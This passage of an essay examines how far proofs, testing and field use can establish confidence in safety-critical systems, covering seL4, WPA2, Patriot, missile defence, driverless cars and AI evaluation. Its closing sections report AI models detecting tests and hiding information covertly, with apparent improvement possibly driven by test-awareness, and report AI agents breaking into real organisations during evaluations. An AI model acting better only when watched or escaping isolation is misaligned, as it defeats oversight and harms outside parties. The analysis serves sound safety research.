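- the kernel correctly manages the processor's cache, a small, fast memory;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- no device other than the processor and its memory manager overwrites the kernel's memory;
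- for the proof of confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The foundation acknowledges that the assumption about leaks is false. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model leaves out such timing channels. The proof is still valid, but it covers only leaks through the channels in the model.

Several of the other assumptions have failed too. The seL4 Foundation reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that belongs to verified versions of the kernel. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two recent examples. The first, which the foundation rated critical, was in every earlier version of the kernel. It meant that certain cache maintenance requests could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. The second could, in rare circumstances,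 let one program overwrite a value that another had stored in the processor. Both faults affected verified versions because the proofs had assumed that the faulty code was correct.

An earlier release had already fixed a similar cache fault on 64-bit Arm processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* lists it as affecting configurations without proofs. Engineers who knew about that fault had a good reason to check the same assumption elsewhere. One advantage of a written list of assumptions is that it helps engineers decide where to look.

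According to the July 2026 release notes, the developers found some of the faults while proving further parts of the kernel. For the following version, they audited code that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting some of the problems. Each round of this work proves something that was previously assumed, or at least corrects the assumption.

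The foundation thinks that researchers could in theory eliminate all the specific assumptions on its list, but some assumptions about the physical world would always remain, and people would have to check those by other means. Gernot Heiser is a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, where the team that created seL4 works. In *seL4* (2026), he estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The first proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code.

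Heiser also explains that nobody can prove a specification captures everything people expect of a system, because those expectations are informal. The developers narrowed this gap by proving particular properties of the specification, such as that one program cannot read another's data without permission. Heiser writes that if the hardware is faulty or somebody makes it misbehave, "all bets are off".

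For a small kernel on a well-documented processor, people can describe the gap quite precisely and keep narrowing it. But even here they only have a list of possible failures, without probabilities. The list was also easier to write than one for an AI agent would be, because a kernel's correct behaviour does not depend on what its users want or how other people will react.

### An assumption that was on no list

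Mathy Vanhoef found a different kind of flaw in WPA2, the standard used to secure Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "handshake" gives both sides a new secret key, which they use to encrypt everything that follows. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005, and others proved the main method of encryption secure. Nobody found a weakness in the handshake for 14 years after its introduction.

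*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a 2017 paper by Vanhoef and a colleague, showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. This resets a counter that the encryption needs to be safe, and the attacker may then be able to decrypt messages. Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device they examined was vulnerable to some form of the attack.

The proofs showed that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity, and both statements remained true during the attack. But the proofs did not model when a device should install the key, so they could not rule out installing it twice. Each part of the system had its own proof, and the problem came from how the parts worked together.

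The seL4 assumption about the cache had been written down before it failed. The handshake proofs didn't mention when the key is installed, so a reader would have had to think of it unprompted. Anyone estimating the model's error in 2016 could have cited two proofs and well over a decade without a successful attack on the handshake, and the estimate would have been much too low.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger eventually repaired the model in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). Theirs was the first to cover the handshake, the encryption and their interaction in enough detail to detect the attack, and they used it to give the first rigorous argument that the corrected standard is secure against attacks of this sort. The new model came three years after the attack, too late to be used to predict it. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, which helps explain the delay.

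People can also assume that a system is isolated without checking, and this assumption failed in tests of AI systems in 2026. That July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face, although they should have been isolated, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

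### Do software accidents come from unsafe requirements?

If the worst mistakes are usually in the description of the task and its surroundings, proofs about programs will prevent few accidents. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson holds a strong version of this view, writing in a 2020 column that egdaylight quotes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

The quotation comes without a count of accidents, but WPA2 is a good example in her favour. The flaw was in the design, so a manufacturer could follow the standard faithfully and still sell a vulnerable device.

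The 16 bugs in the verified systems are harder to interpret, partly because they are bugs in prototypes rather than accidents. Only two were in the specifications. But Leveson also counts wrong assumptions about a program's surroundings as flawed requirements, and if we include the 11 bugs in the shim layer, the total rises to 13. Some of those could also be classed as programming errors. Verdi, for example, could lose data because it erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one. We can call this a programming error or a missing requirement to keep the old backup until the new one was safe. The claim that flawed requirements are to blame is difficult to refute, because after almost any accident somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it.

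Testing is also a reason to expect the pattern Leveson describes, even if programmers make many ordinary mistakes. Companies test safety-critical software thoroughly before they use it. Testers compare the program with its requirements, so they tend to find places where the two disagree and miss places where both are wrong. The mistakes that survive to cause accidents will therefore be mainly in the requirements.

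Her claim is therefore plausible for carefully tested industrial software, although "virtually all" needs a count to support it. It suggests that once a program has been thoroughly tested, proving that it meets its requirements will address only a small part of the remaining danger. Proofs are still useful, since they can replace or strengthen some of the testing that removes the other mistakes.

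### Do learned models find the laws behind the data?

Proponents expect machines to learn the world model from data when it must cover things nobody can describe in full, such as people and markets. Their best hope is that a model that predicts well enough will capture the laws behind the data. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately, and Isaac Newton later found laws that explained those orbits and much else. A model that captured such laws could be reliable in situations that its training data did not contain.

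Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position in simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated sequences. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

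The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's laws. Under those laws, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together form the state of the system. A network that had learned the state should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on it. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true gravitational forces in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest, which it did poorly.

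Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that its answers implied. They repeated this for five different samples of solar systems:

```
Newton's law:                     force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²
Implied by one sample:            force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
Implied by another sample:        force ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁))
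```

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Neither of the implied formulas includes r. The network produced a different formula for each sample, and none was close to the truth. When the researchers gave a second model the true state, the same method recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that each worked for part of the data.

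They found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, until at least about 90 per cent of each network's preferred moves were legal. Then they trained each network further on small, artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board position. One score measured whether the network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The other measured whether it told different boards apart. A perfect network would score 1 on both.

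The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A network with the same architecture but no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games had not led the transformer to use the board as a basis for new tasks. The networks did better on a simpler problem, in which a marker moves along a line of up to five positions, but their scores fell as the line got longer.

The networks had learned something closer to the list of legal moves. They tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept the distinctions that helped with its original task and lost others.

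This is a serious problem for a guarantee, because a safety specification about the number of white pieces would rely on distinctions that the network had not needed to learn. Vafa and colleagues tried three questions of this type, including which player had more pieces on the board. Networks that scored better on the artificial tasks generally learned to answer these questions better.

The experiments do not show that learned models are always inadequate. If a specification concerned only the planets' positions, it might not matter that the network had not learned the forces. The networks were also small by current standards, and each was trained on a single kind of data. Other researchers have recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Their result supports combining learned models with what people already know about a system's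 structure, which is easier for a power grid than for a market.

The orbit experiment shows that a low error on one task reveals little about the error on another. An agent that could move planets or launch a rocket between them would need to know about forces, and the network's excellent record of predicting positions would not have shown the agent's designers that the network lacked this knowledge. The researchers discovered the weakness because they already knew Newton's law and could compare the network with it. Nobody has an equivalent law for the environments in which AI agents will deal with people and institutions.

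## Second point of dispute: can confidence be had without a trial under real conditions?

If nobody can say how much a model differs from the world, people can still run the system and count its failures. Parnas thought this was the only way to come to trust large software. Engineers can calculate how long they would need to run a system, and for the most demanding systems that time is discouragingly long.

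### How much a clean record proves

Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, treated testing as a problem of random sampling. Suppose a program fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is

```
Pr( no failure in N tests )  =  (1 − p)^N
```

A program that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean run of that length is poor evidence against it. Testers who want 99 per cent confidence have to continue until such a program would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of getting so far:

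```
0.999^N  ≤  0.01
N  ≥  ln(0.01) / ln(0.999)  ≈  4,603
```

Ruling out a small failure rate p takes roughly 4.6/p tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 4.6 million tests.

The formula holds only if the tests are representative of real use and testers notice every failure. For SDI, one use of the system was a whole nuclear war, so 4,603 real trials were impossible, and nobody knew how to draw a representative sample of such wars for a simulator.

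### Failure rates too low to measure

Some civil aviation equipment must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd, because even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

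In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar figure. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
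|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

Even if programmers could predict when a program will be good enough from how its failure rate falls with each repair, finding the remaining faults could take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years.

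The wait is so long because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

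Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that could be tested in a reasonable time. If a system gets only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because an aircraft's flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. But it may apply to a missile defence, which might be used only once, since a fast enough computer could simulate thousands of wars overnight.

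Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the earlier paper, that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The remaining doubt is whether the program that simulates the surroundings is accurate, and whether the test judges each answer correctly. Smith raised the same objection to simulation, and running more simulated wars does not answer it.

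### What proof can add to testing

People seldom know nothing about a program before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to combine what they know with a clean record. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

```
Pr( no failure in the next t hours )  =  ( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )^a
```

The numbers a and b represent the tester's beliefs before the test. For a tester who starts in complete ignorance, a = 1 and b = 0, and the chance of running another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

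Suppose the testers want an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000. This means they must have believed before the test that the system had an even chance of running 999,000 hours without failure, so the test adds almost nothing to their confidence.

A developer's past successes rarely justify such a strong belief. If a method has produced an adequate program in all n attempts, and people knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will be inadequate. Even this assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar programs are.

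Proof looks more promising. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought it might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where it had done so. By 2011 they had a clearer account, in which a proof is evidence that a program is perfect (it will never fail in use), not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

The distinction matters most for a system with a long life. Suppose testing has shown that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses. A program failing at that rate is almost certain to fail at some point in 100,000 uses. But if there is a 95 per cent chance that the program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 5 per cent, however long people use it. A believable proof can therefore justify long-term confidence that no practical amount of testing can.

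Perfection in this sense requires the specification and the assumptions about the surroundings to be correct, so doubts about the model still limit confidence that a system is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The 16 bugs in three verified systems and the published defects of seL4 are a small start on such a record.

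*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues against this use of probability, on the grounds that the statistical methods make unwarranted assumptions about software. It quotes an aviation standard that gives no guidance on these methods because their results do not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had already answered this objection. They replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation that ends in low confidence has told people something they needed to know. I find no good answer to this in the standard, which lists good practices instead of giving a number.

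British nuclear regulators instead limited how much a power station's safety could depend on software. By 1993 their guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

The telephone network, which SDI's defenders often cited, is a reason for such caution. Its switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a software fault spread from switch to switch and caused a large outage.

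### The Patriot at Dhahran

SDI never produced a full defence, so nobody has tested Parnas's prediction directly. But the United States and its allies have since built many smaller defences and used some of them in war.

The first was Patriot, an anti-aircraft system that the US Army had adapted to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

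Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the computer kept time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes the sequence:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number.
2. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer converted the count into seconds. Its registers held only 24 binary digits, and one-tenth has no exact binary form, so the result was slightly too small.
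3. The error grew with the count, and so with the time since somebody last switched the system on.
4. The radar looked for the missile only inside a "range gate", a zone around the predicted position. A large enough error put the zone in the wrong place.

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (limit of tracking) |
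| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock and taken at most about a minute and a half.

The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would stay in one place for a few hours and then move to avoid detection. The error that accumulated over a few hours was harmless against a target flying at twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound.

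This also shows how 4,603 clean tests can give false confidence. If testers had run every mock engagement within an hour of starting the computer, they would never have seen the gate move by more than 7 metres. They could have claimed 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, and the battery would still have been unable to track a Scud on its fifth day of continuous operation.

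Parnas had written that programmers make software reliable by repairing it in service, and the Patriot's software was nearly repaired in time. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots and reported on 11 February that the gate moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army had a corrected program ready on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery that long. The new program reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

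American commanders had recorders too, but chose not to attach them for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Even so, programmers modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Each modification took at least an hour or two to install, so they could not have delivered even one during the 30 to 90 minutes that Parnas expected an SDI war to last.

### Defences that have fought and one that has not

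Patriot's record in 1991 was poor. In September 1992, a second GAO report found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9 per cent of its wartime engagements. The Army kept improving the system, but new conditions exposed more mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Twenty years later, Patriots in Ukraine were destroying Russian ballistic missiles of types they had never been used against. But the improvement did not last, and in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, apparently because Russia had changed how its missiles manoeuvred in their last seconds. Past interceptions therefore show only how well a defence worked against the tactics the enemy was using at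 the time.

Israel has had the most practice at missile defence. Its Iron Dome system has intercepted thousands of short-range rockets since 2011. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at the country over twelve days, and Israel says its longer-range defences stopped more than 80 per cent of them. Crews and programmers could learn from each day's attack before the next. The defence was extremely valuable even though it let through more than one missile in ten, because those missiles carried conventional explosives. The same failure rate against nuclear warheads would have been catastrophic.

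Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that defends the United States itself against long-range missiles, has never been used in combat. Its interceptors have been deployed in Alaska and California since 2004, and by the end of 2023 they had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests. These tests were not a random sample, because the organisers planned each one in detail and changed the interceptors between tests. Even if they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 34 to 78 per cent.

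Simulation was supposed to substitute for testing under real conditions, but in the mid-2010s the Pentagon's office for operational testing reported that it could not quantify the system's performance because too few ground tests had used accredited simulations, meaning ones checked and approved for the purpose. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment had named the "difficulty of testing that software realistically" as the main obstacle.

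So the defences that people have good reason to trust are those used repeatedly in combat, against attacks that left time for repairs. This supports Parnas's claim about where confidence comes from, but not the stronger claim that an untried defence will fail. Some of these systems worked the first time they were used against a new kind of missile, and their earlier record against similar missiles had given people some reason to expect that.

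### Golden Dome

The American government is again attempting a missile defence closer to the scale of SDI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, called Golden Dome, has started with a much narrower goal. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

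The first stage consists mostly of systems that the armed forces already own. This is sensible because some of those systems have a combat record. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein called connecting existing systems the fastest way to a credible defence.

The connections themselves are new, however. An Army general told reporters that commanders would be able to use "any sensor, best shooter" across the country, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). The Eastport group thought this kind of close coordination would make a defence hard to test. The deputy commander of the task force preparing to operate the system said in October that there was "a lot we still have to figure out".

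In November 2026 the programme's deputy director said that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests are hard to obtain. Without knowing how many tests there were or what the testers simulated, outsiders cannot apply even the simple formula for clean runs.

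Secrecy had the same effect on SDI. The Defense Department would not let the Office of Technology Assessment publish three chapters on how an enemy might counter the defence, and the Office complained that this "stifles rational public debate". This time the Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that carrying out the full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein estimates that his own programme will cost $185 billion.

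The most novel part is a fleet of armed satellites meant to destroy missiles in flight, which no country has deployed. Twelve companies won contracts for prototypes in April 2026. Guetlein announced in August that they had passed initial ground tests, which covered separate components such as propulsion and sending data from sensors to interceptors.

The Pentagon has since removed SpaceX and two other firms from the competition to write the software that would control the interceptors because they had not done well enough in the first stage, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

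Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass, a company will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. That would be a real achievement, but it would not show whether the interceptor can deal with decoys. The Pentagon aims to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028, though its funding is in dispute. On this schedule, the part of Golden Dome that most resembles SDI will have had very little realistic testing, and Parnas's objection applies to it almost unchanged. The objection applies less to the first stage, which faces a smaller threat with more familiar equipment.

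### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are nearly the opposite case, because their developers can test them on the roads where people will use them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving that would take. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, it has to cover

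```
−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles)  ≈  275 million miles
```

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

Companies then put a few cars into service and let the miles accumulate. By September 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had logged about 127 million miles with no human driver. At the average human rate, that distance would produce 1.4 deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Crashes with injuries are much more frequent, and the evidence on them is strong. Waymo reports roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

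These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crashes it must report to the government, and outsiders can check much of the data. The figures apply only to the cities and weather in which the cars have driven. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that any program has a failure rate only in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert that rate into the rate for another environment.

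Because the cars run the same software, they can also make the same mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The problem had not shown up clearly, if at all, in millions of miles of driving until the cars began to meet more school buses. The company could then correct the whole fleet at once. Parnas thought software becomes trustworthy through this process of use and correction, which worked here because a single car's mistake might kill someone but could not destroy a city.

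The developers started with little statistical evidence about deaths. They relied on simulation, closed tracks and human safety drivers to make the first trips tolerable, and collected the evidence afterwards, so their experience does not show that Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic was too pessimistic.

### Tests that an AI model can recognise

The formula for clean tests assumes that a system works the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. That is true of a car's brakes, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

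In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If we picked one transcript of each kind at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

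A model that can tell a test from real use does not necessarily behave differently in the two. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. In one model, the rate of such actions across a range of tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after training, the models' written reasoning also included more statements that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the tests cannot show how much.

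Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see about one failure in 10,000 tests. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 in use, they will need about 46,000 tests without a failure, instead of 4,603. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can rule out that rate.

These measurements concern models from 2025, and more capable ones are probably at least as good at detecting a test. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also look inside the network for signs that it has detected the test. But realistic tests have their own risks. In the 2026 evaluations, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into real companies' systems.

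### Deployment as the trial

A real trial of an AI system has to test the version that people will rely on, using tasks that arise as they would in practice. The system must have no reason to think the consequences are staged, and somebody has to notice when it fails. Ordinary deployment is the easiest way to meet all of these conditions except the last.

An AI system can also produce evidence quickly. At a million tasks a day, it needs less than five days to complete the 4.6 million tasks without a failure that would rule out a failure rate of one in a million. But tasks from one week share that week's conditions, just as a million one-hour tests of Patriot would all have run with a recently started clock. They may not reveal a failure that depends on a rare event or on an opponent who is waiting for a better moment.

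Developers can limit the damage by releasing a system in stages. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a tester who starts in ignorance gives an idea of what this achieves. Suppose that an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a serious failure:

```
Chance that the next 10 are also clean:        1,000 / 1,010      ≈  99%
Chance that the next 100 are also clean:       1,000 / 1,100      ≈  91%
Chance that the next 1,000 are also clean:     1,000 / 2,000      =  50%
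Chance that the next 999,000 are also clean:   1,000 / 1,000,000  =  0.1%
```

Going from 1,000 tasks to a million in many small stages does not improve the 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding a serious failure, because the chances for each stage multiply to the same figure. A tester who knows this little should expect a serious failure along the way. Staging helps because the failure will probably come while the agent is still doing limited work, and people can stop and repair it before they go on. If the first serious failure would be irreversible, staging loses this benefit, and the developers need good evidence from elsewhere before they begin.

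Repairs also interrupt a program's operating record. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the only way to be sure a correction has not introduced a new fault is to run the corrected program for a long time. When developers replace a whole AI model, some confidence in the old model may carry over to the new one, but nobody can say how much without a measure of how similar the two are.

Staged deployment provides the least evidence about the parts of a system that exist for emergencies. A gatekeeper may approve a million harmless purchases in its first month without receiving a single action of the kind it was built to block. Its developers can and should test it with dangerous actions, but they have to invent those actions, just as the designers of a simulated missile attack have to invent the enemy's behavior. The gatekeeper is first tested under real conditions when an AI system proposes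 a dangerous action that the gatekeeper's developers did not think of.
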